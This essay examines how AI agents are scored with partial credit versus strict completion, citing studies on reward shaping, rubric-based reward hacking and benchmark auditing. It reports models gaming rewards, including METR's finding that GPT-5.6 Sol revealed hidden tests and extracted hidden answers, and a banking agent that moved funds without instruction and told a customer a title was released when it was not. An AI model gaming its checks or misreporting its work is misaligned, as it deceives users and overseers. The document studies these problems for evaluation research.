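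Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of extra reward avoids this problem. The designer gives each state *s* of the task a *potential* Φ(s), a guess at how close it is to success. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives this *shaping reward* on top of its normal reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an attempt of *t* steps, the shaping rewards, discounted in the same way, add up to

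γᵗΦ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The shaping reward therefore can't change which *policy*, or way of choosing actions, is best. If the potential were the boat's progress round the course, and γ were 1, the boat would lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, and looping would earn nothing. Checkpoint rewards without this form have no such guarantee.

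The theorem concerns only the best possible policy, and a real training run may end far from it. It also doesn't justify rewarding a partial score at the end of a task. Under the theorem, an agent that gets nine of the ten entries right on an expense claim earns credit as it works, then loses all of it when it submits the claim. If GRPO compares only the total reward of each attempt, shaping doesn't help, because it changes every total by the same amount. Developers who use GRPO this way and want a training signal from unfinished work have to reward the final partial score, which changes what they are asking the model to do.

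### Rewarding the share of tests passed

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of reward matters. They trained three small models to write programs, rewarding them either for the share of tests passed or only for passing every test, and kept all other settings the same. They then measured how often the models' programs passed every test on new problems.

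| Model and training method | Solved in one attempt: strict reward | Share reward | Solved at least once in 16: strict reward | Share reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| The same model, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

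RLOO is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. With GRPO, the first model learned faster at the start when it earned partial credit, but this lead had almost disappeared by the end. Partial credit didn't make the hardest problems solvable either, since the model solved nearly the same training problems under both rewards. Over 16 attempts, training with the strict reward led to scores about two percentage points higher in every comparison, but that is roughly eight problems out of 403, so the difference may not mean much.

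Li and colleagues think partial credit failed to help because the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. Suppose a problem has 20 tests. A crude program that tries every possibility might pass the 18 with small inputs and be far too slow for the other two. A program with the right method and one misplaced index might pass only two tests. Rewarding the share of tests passed gives the crude program a higher score, although the other program needs only one correction. And when no attempt passes every test, the training updates from the partly successful attempts push the model in different directions and largely cancel out.

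Models trained on partial scores solved whole problems about as often as models trained on a strict reward, which gives credit only for complete solutions. This is fairly reassuring about gaming. But these were short programming problems, many of which the models could already solve. If an agent never finishes a job that takes several hours, a strict reward would give it nothing to learn from, and partial credit might work much better.

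### Rewarding a judge's score

The harm is easier to see when a model does the grading. Gao and colleagues studied *reward models*, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the small ones, by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of *n* answers, and tracked the large model's score.

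It rose at first and then fell, while the score from the small model went on rising. For picking the best of *n*, the large model's score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at α/2β, and by twice that distance the whole improvement has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. They point out that the normal noise of the hundred-versions example could never produce such a fall, so something worse than luck must have been involved. A smaller reward model or less training data made the problem worse.

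Rubrics ought to be harder to exploit than a single overall impression, because they list what a good answer contains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested this with medical and science questions. One judge graded the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models regraded them with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited to the model being trained for which all three panel models denied credit.

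With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

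The grader's most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to mark a criterion as met when it required two things and the answer contained only one. This gave credit for partial answers on a check that was supposed to be all or nothing. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, because the model produced more of the same kinds of exploit rather than new ones.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. Even when a model was trained with a stronger judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. An answer can meet many of the criteria by mentioning something, which encourages longer answers with more claims. The judges without a rubric were also models, so a doctor might have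 disagreed with them.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a similar trade-off within the rubric. As the total score rose, scores for some qualities fell, and the model favoured the qualities covered by the most criteria. If eight criteria concern completeness and one concerns brevity, an answer that loses the point for brevity but gains two for completeness scores higher overall. Their remedy compares answers on each quality separately, so that the number of criteria for each quality matters less.

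### A model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes/no legal questions but deliberately rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%.

The model may not have become worse at law. It gave a properly formatted answer 90% of the time before training and 10.9% afterwards. The reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit (a token is a word or part of one), so the model filled the available space and usually ran out before the final line, where the answer belonged. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, but there were only about 35 such answers. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or just kept getting cut off, but a test with a higher token limit would show which.

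They also tracked a "true reward" during training, which gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. It stayed close to zero throughout. A model that guesses and a model that never answers both average zero on that scale, so a developer watching only this number would have missed the collapse. The study demonstrates well how a model can satisfy a reward without doing the job, but it is weak evidence about ordinary partial scores because a finished answer did not need any of the three features.

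### Judges that credit failed agents

An agent's report can read well even when the agent has failed. The agent may confirm the customer's identity, explain its plan and end with a polite confirmation, although the booking produced an error. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to help judges catch such failures. They showed a model some runs with known outcomes and had it revise the judge's rubric until the verdicts matched those outcomes more often.

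On customer-service tasks, a standard judge passed 17.3% of failed runs, and one with the revised rubric passed 11.5%. This is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues call it roughly half, and the whole difference comes from three runs. The judges' overall agreement with the real outcomes didn't differ significantly. The same 7-billion-parameter model was both agent and judge, so stronger judges may behave differently.

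The two judges in this study over-credited failures even though no agent had been trained to win their approval. Such training would add to the problem if writing a convincing confirmation were easier than making the booking.

### Three measurements of one model

An evaluation's result sometimes depends mostly on how the evaluators score suspicious successes. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR considers it cheating to exploit bugs in the test environment or to use a strategy that the task rules out. In some submissions, the model included code that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

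| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. This rule may underestimate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because the model might have been able to do those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a model this capable.

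METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would be more informative than any scoring rule, though it takes work and may reveal new loopholes. In January, METR (2026) had already changed or removed tasks in the same suite, some of them because they were easy to exploit.

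The figures also don't show what caused the cheating. Training that rewarded passing tests is an obvious possible cause, but METR didn't compare versions of the model with and without that training, and it thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### Did optimisation widen the gap?

A growing difference between partial score and strict completion isn't enough to show an optimisation gap. If an agent goes from passing three of every task's ten checks to passing nine, its averaging gap widens from 30 points to 90 through real improvement alone, because it still completes no tasks.

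Better evidence comes from following one model through training and comparing the score it is rewarded for with one it isn't. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) did this for rubrics, using a stronger judge from a different family of models. The stronger judge's score rose and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. If the training judge had merely been too generous from the start, the gap between the two scores would have stayed constant. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge's errors may have changed as the answers changed. Human graders or real outcomes would help to rule that out.

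Even then, the decline might come from long training in general rather than from the reward. A second run that changes only the reward can test this. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of two judges is among the best evidence available because only the judge differed between the runs. Only the run with the weak judge got worse on HealthBench.

Outsiders rarely have access to the versions of a commercial model from before and during training, but they can compare its results on a public benchmark with its results on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. If the model scores lower on the new tasks, but models built before the benchmark existed don't, that suggests its developers fitted it to the public tasks.

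In METR's code reviews, maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests, but the reviews can't show whether training on tests widened this gap between passing and being accepted. Tests have never covered documentation or readability, so much of the gap could have existed before any developer trained on tests. To show that training widened it, researchers would have to give maintainers patches from successive stages of the same training run and find that the maintainers accepted a shrinking share of the patches that passed.

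## The case for partial credit and how to score it

A developer can measure partial progress without training on it. This is often useful because scoring only full completion is least informative on hard tasks, where nearly every attempt fails and gets the same zero.

### What failed runs can show

Fu and colleagues tested two versions of UI-TARS on a Mac. Both scored 1.4% on strict completion, but the larger one passed more checks. A developer who saw only the strict scores might abandon an approach that was working.

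Checks can also show where a system is weak. Fu and colleagues labelled each check with the ability it tests. Working from screenshots alone, GPT-5.4 passed 98% of the checks on handling files and 90% on system settings, but only 55% of those that required looking something up. In the same set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 81% of the file checks and none on system settings. The two models need different improvements, which their strict completion rates alone would not show.

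*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) used partial scores to sort failures by how they ended. It tested agents on 133 phone tasks in 26 imitation iPhone apps, which hold the messages, bookings and bank records of one fictional person. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and received a text description of each screen, passed 52% of the tasks and met 81% of the criteria. Five leading models failed 422 runs in this set-up. In 51% of these, the agent used up its 50 steps. In 23%, it stopped early after meeting at least two-thirds of the criteria, and in the other 26% it stopped early with less done. An agent that stops with most of the work done may need only a reminder to reread the request, but a reminder wouldn't help an agent that has run out of steps.

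The criteria also made an improvement easier to see. When Jang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5, a weaker model, special tools for each app, its pass rate rose from 12.8% to 24.8%, and the average share of criteria it met rose from 33% to 68%.

Partial scores are easy to inflate, though. Jang and colleagues also tried a judge that looked at each screenshot separately and counted a criterion as met if any screenshot seemed to meet it, so an agent could earn credit for an entry it later deleted. This judge gave an average score of 83%, compared with 70% from human graders. It wrongly accepted 188 criteria, while a judge that read each run as a whole wrongly accepted 79.

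### Halfway through a simulated attack

Partial scores can also give early warning of a dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview then finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A count of finished attacks would have stayed at zero until then, but the average had already shown a lot of progress.

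But models that average 16 steps can have very different chances of finishing. If every attempt stopped at a very hard 17th step, the model would never finish. If half the attempts failed at the first step and the rest succeeded, it would finish 50% of the time. If every step carried the same risk of failure and the first failure ended the attempt, it would finish about 22% of the time. Evaluators need to know where each attempt stopped to tell these cases apart.

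The attack is also a single case, and it is easy to pick out in hindsight. To find out how reliable such warnings are, someone would have to record how often a model gets halfway through a test like this and how soon another model then finishes it.

### Are sudden jumps an illusion?

Forecasters have argued for years about whether AI abilities really appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In many of their examples, scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose steeply. If abilities do appear this way, testing today's models may not help predict what the next one can do.

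Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. Suppose also that five models of increasing size get from 50% to 90% of tokens right, and that their errors are independent.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
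|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens correct | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Whole answers correct | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

Accuracy per token rises by ten points with each model. But on a 100-question test, the first model would probably score zero and the second might well too, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly a model or two later.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real results. When they scored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens instead of by whole answers, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. Larger tests also showed that small models did better than guessing, which the original tests had been too small to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image models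 by choosing a harsh enough metric. They concluded that many of the published examples were poor evidence that models gain abilities suddenly, but they didn't claim that this can never happen.

One reply is that people often need the whole answer. Wei argued in a 2023 blog post that partial credit for a wrong sum is arbitrary and doesn't help in testing arithmetic. In the hotel claim, for example, if the right amount is €184, an agent that enters €984 and one that enters €183 both get two of the three digits right, though the first is off by €800 and the second by €1. The accounts department can't pay either amount. A steady improvement in digits can therefore produce a real and sudden improvement in usefulness.

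Another reply is that some jumps remain under smooth metrics, which give credit for small improvements. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their *loss*, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when they were scored with smooth metrics.

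Forecasters most need to know whether a smooth metric predicts complete success. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a case where one did. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve some of the short programming problems from Chen and colleagues, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were good for most groups of problems but too optimistic for the easiest. The smooth metric was the average logarithm of the success rate, which gave no credit for partly correct programs. With enough attempts at each problem, OpenAI could measure even very low rates of complete success, so it didn't need partial credit to see a trend.

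Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that a forecaster has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change, as well as that of the right one. If a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 30% to 40%, but raises that of one wrong option from 25% to 45%, it will pick that wrong option instead of the right one.

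Among current agents, partial scores and counts of finished tasks can agree closely. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and agent software on 300 web tasks. Whenever two combinations differed by more than two points in partial score, the higher-scoring one finished at least as many tasks. But these tasks have only about three criteria each, which leaves little room for the two measures to diverge. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, which has 27 checks per task, extra steps sometimes raised the partial score but hardly changed the number of finished tasks. Agreement across current systems may also not hold for the next one.

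### When the grader is wrong

Another weakness of strict completion is that it depends on every check being right. Dong and colleagues found a 15.3% error rate in their audit of recorded failures (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%), and the causes varied by benchmark. WebArena's scripts rejected acceptable work in 5 of 23 failed runs, and OSWorld's scripts rejected valid solutions in 8 of 57. In AssistantBench, 5 of 23 failures were wrong because the task itself had broken, for example when a search engine stopped working or required proof that the user was human.

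These errors matter most when scores are low. Suppose a system's official completion rate is 20%, but 10.7% of the runs marked as failures actually succeeded, which is the audit's figure for good work that scripts rejected. Its true rate would be about 29%. A system with an official rate of 90% would gain only about one point. Both estimates assume that every recorded pass is correct, which the audit didn't test.

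Programming benchmarks have similar faults. Two audits that OpenAI published in 2026 both found tests that reject correct code. One, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as broken. A separate review of the flagged tasks, with five engineers on each, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

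Some of the tests require a detail that the instructions never mention. Others are too weak and let an incomplete fix pass, so the faults don't all lower the score. The best pass rate on these tasks had reached 80.3%, yet only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, depending on which count is right. The leading model must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8% of the benchmark by the lower count of broken tasks and at least 14% by the higher. Weak tests can explain some of those passes. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or reproduced the original fix from its training data.

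A single faulty check can turn a flawless run into a failure, so even a very good grader can distort strict completion rates when tasks have many checks. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 1% of the checks an agent has met, and its mistakes are independent. A flawless agent would have a partial score of 99% regardless of the number of checks, but its strict completion rate would be 76% with 27 checks per task and 57% with 56.

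Strict completion is very sensitive to a harsh grader but fairly safe from a lenient one, unless agents usually miss just one check. If an agent misses three checks and the grader wrongly accepts 10% of missed checks, the run has only a 0.1% chance of counting as a full pass. The partial score would rise a little with each wrongly accepted check.

Kerboua and colleagues reduce the risk of harsh grading by giving many criteria more than one chance to pass. A script checks the result first. If it doesn't accept the result, a second program looks for patterns in what the agent did, and then a model judge reads the run. The criterion passes if any of the three accepts it. This can rescue a correct solution that nobody expected, but it also gives the graders more chances to accept bad work by mistake. When a criterion has one unambiguous answer, such as an exact name, only the script's check counts.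 The three judges they considered each agreed with human graders on about 90% of criteria, so these choices can affect many verdicts.

### One failed run, four scores

A designer who gives partial credit also has to decide how much each missed check should lower the score. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) describes a failed run that shows how much the score depends on this decision. An agent at a simulated bank had to settle the sale of a customer's truck. The proceeds had to pay off the truck loan and the interest owed on a credit line. The customer wanted to keep some of the rest for payroll and pay down the credit line with the remainder, but hadn't said how much to keep.

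The agent noticed that the amount was missing but didn't ask. It put the remaining $10,105.91 into the customer's operating account, although the customer wanted only $6,000 there. It also told the customer that the bank had released its claim on the truck, when the agent had only requested the release.

The table simplifies the task to eight checks. The weights are invented.

| Check | Met? | Weight |
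|---|---|---|
| Use the amount that actually arrived | Yes | 5 |
| Pay off the truck loan | Yes | 15 |
| Pay the interest on the credit line | Yes | 10 |
| Get the customer's instruction before moving the rest | No | 25 |
| Move the rest out of the holding account | Yes | 5 |
| Divide it as the customer wants | No | 20 |
| Request release of the truck's title | Yes | 5 |
| Tell the customer the true status of the title | No | 15 |

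With equal weights, the agent scores 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. The other three rules give lower scores:

- **Weights by importance:** the checks it met add up to 40%.
- **Prerequisites:** moving and dividing the money both require the customer's instruction. The agent loses its credit for moving the money, which leaves 4 out of 8, or 50%.
- **A mandatory check:** if the agent must get the instruction, missing it reduces the whole score to zero.

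None of these numbers measures how much harm the agent did. The money was still in the customer's own account, so an employee could move $4,105.91 to the credit line in a minute or two. But the message had already gone out, and the customer might have acted on it. If an employee had reviewed the work before anything was sent or moved, both mistakes would have been easy to fix.

### What each rule costs

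Weights let a designer give more credit for the parts that matter most. Khanal and colleagues call their weighted score the *graceful degradation score*, and rely on it when models almost never succeed on every attempt. They ran ten open-weight models on tasks of different lengths, for a total of 23,392 runs. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest. On document tasks, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The difference suggests that how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. But anyone who disagrees with the weights can fairly dispute the scores, and even well-chosen weights let an agent offset a fatal error with points earned on other parts.

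Prerequisites can keep an agent from getting credit it hasn't earned. In one of the web tasks, the agent has to say whether a video about electronics shows anyone soldering, and it has a good chance of guessing right without opening the video. In the system that Kerboua and colleagues use, any criterion that depends on a failed one also fails, so a designer can make credit for the answer depend on having watched the video.

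The disadvantage is that one grading mistake can carry over to later checks. Suppose each of five checks depends on the one before, and the grader wrongly fails the first. A flawless agent then scores zero, whereas it would score 80% if the checks were separate. An agent also loses credit for later steps if it finds a legitimate route that skips a step the designer thought was necessary.

Of these rules, mandatory checks work best for errors that nothing else can make up for. In the truck task, Rupawalla confirmed that an agent would fail the relevant requirement even if it guessed the right $6,000, because it would have moved the customer's money without permission. But a score with many mandatory checks is almost the same as strict completion. Of Claude Opus 5.5's 200 attempts at tasks that required no further conversation with the user, 112 scored zero, 84 earned full marks and four fell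 in between. On one task, all 32 attempts by four models scored zero because they failed the same check on how much the bank could pay out. A developer has to look at the results of individual checks to learn anything from those zeros.

Publishing partial and strict scores side by side takes little extra work and avoids choosing one rule for every reader. The pair would be much more useful alongside the share of runs that score zero and the score of an agent that does nothing.

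None of these rules can detect a requirement missing from the list, so some experts need to look at whole results. They should review a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures, because either verdict can be wrong. Suppose a system has a strict completion rate of 60%. Experts accept 40 of 50 full passes and 5 of 50 failures. The estimated share of usable work is

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 52%

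With a sample this small, the true acceptance rate for full passes could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Larger samples soon become expensive. OpenAI's audit needed 1,430 reviews to have five engineers look at each of 286 tasks.

### Choosing a score for a decision

If an agent will work without supervision, the strict completion rate is the best measure to start with, because nobody will repair the unfinished tasks. How high the rate needs to be depends on what failures cost. If each correct expense claim saves a company €10 and each wrong one costs €40 to put right, the agent breaks even when it gets 80% of claims right. Even if the agent's partial score is high, mandatory checks should cover the errors the company could not tolerate even once in a thousand claims, and experts should review a sample of full passes to see whether the work is usable.

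When a person will review and repair the work, partial progress can matter more than the completion rate. Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand and 15 minutes to review. One agent finishes 40% of reports, but a person has to rewrite the others from scratch. Another finishes only 20%, but its failures take 25 minutes to repair. Including review, the average report takes 51 minutes of staff time with the first agent and 35 with the second. The unmergeable patches in METR's small code review are a real example of failures worth repairing. METR roughly estimates that repairing one would take about half as long as writing a solution from scratch.

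Repair time is a better measure here than the partial score, because the number of missed checks can be a poor guide to how much work is left. In another banking task from Rupawalla, an agent had to divide assets among three business partners. In 15 attempts, the agent left out a $275 debt owed to the partnership, which made all three payments wrong. Someone who spotted the omission could correct all three with one recalculation, but finding it might take much longer, since the payments still added up to the right total.

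To diagnose failures, developers should look at the results of individual checks and at records of what the agent did. In 29.5% of the genuine failures that Dong and colleagues examined, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Neither a partial score nor strict completion would reveal such loops, but a simple program could flag most of them, after some testing to make sure it ignores pages that are just slow to load.

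Forecasters need both strict and partial scores over time, on the same version of the same tasks. When strict completion is close to zero, many repeated attempts may reveal a small success rate that is already rising. If that many attempts would be too expensive, the partial score can at least show whether systems are getting further. To predict task completion from partial scores, forecasters should fit the relationship between the two scores on older systems, then test whether it predicts the results of a newer one.

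Safety evaluators should give partial progress more weight than a buyer would, because a false alarm usually does less harm than missing a dangerous ability. For the same reason, they should be especially worried about graders that wrongly fail a run. They can also start some attempts partway through a task, with the earlier steps already done correctly. A model that always gets stuck at step 17 but can complete steps 18 to 32 from a correct starting point could need only a single improvement, or a little help from a person, to finish the task. Evaluators should decide before testing how much progress would trigger stronger safeguards, so that nobody can dismiss a worrying score because the model didn't quite finish.
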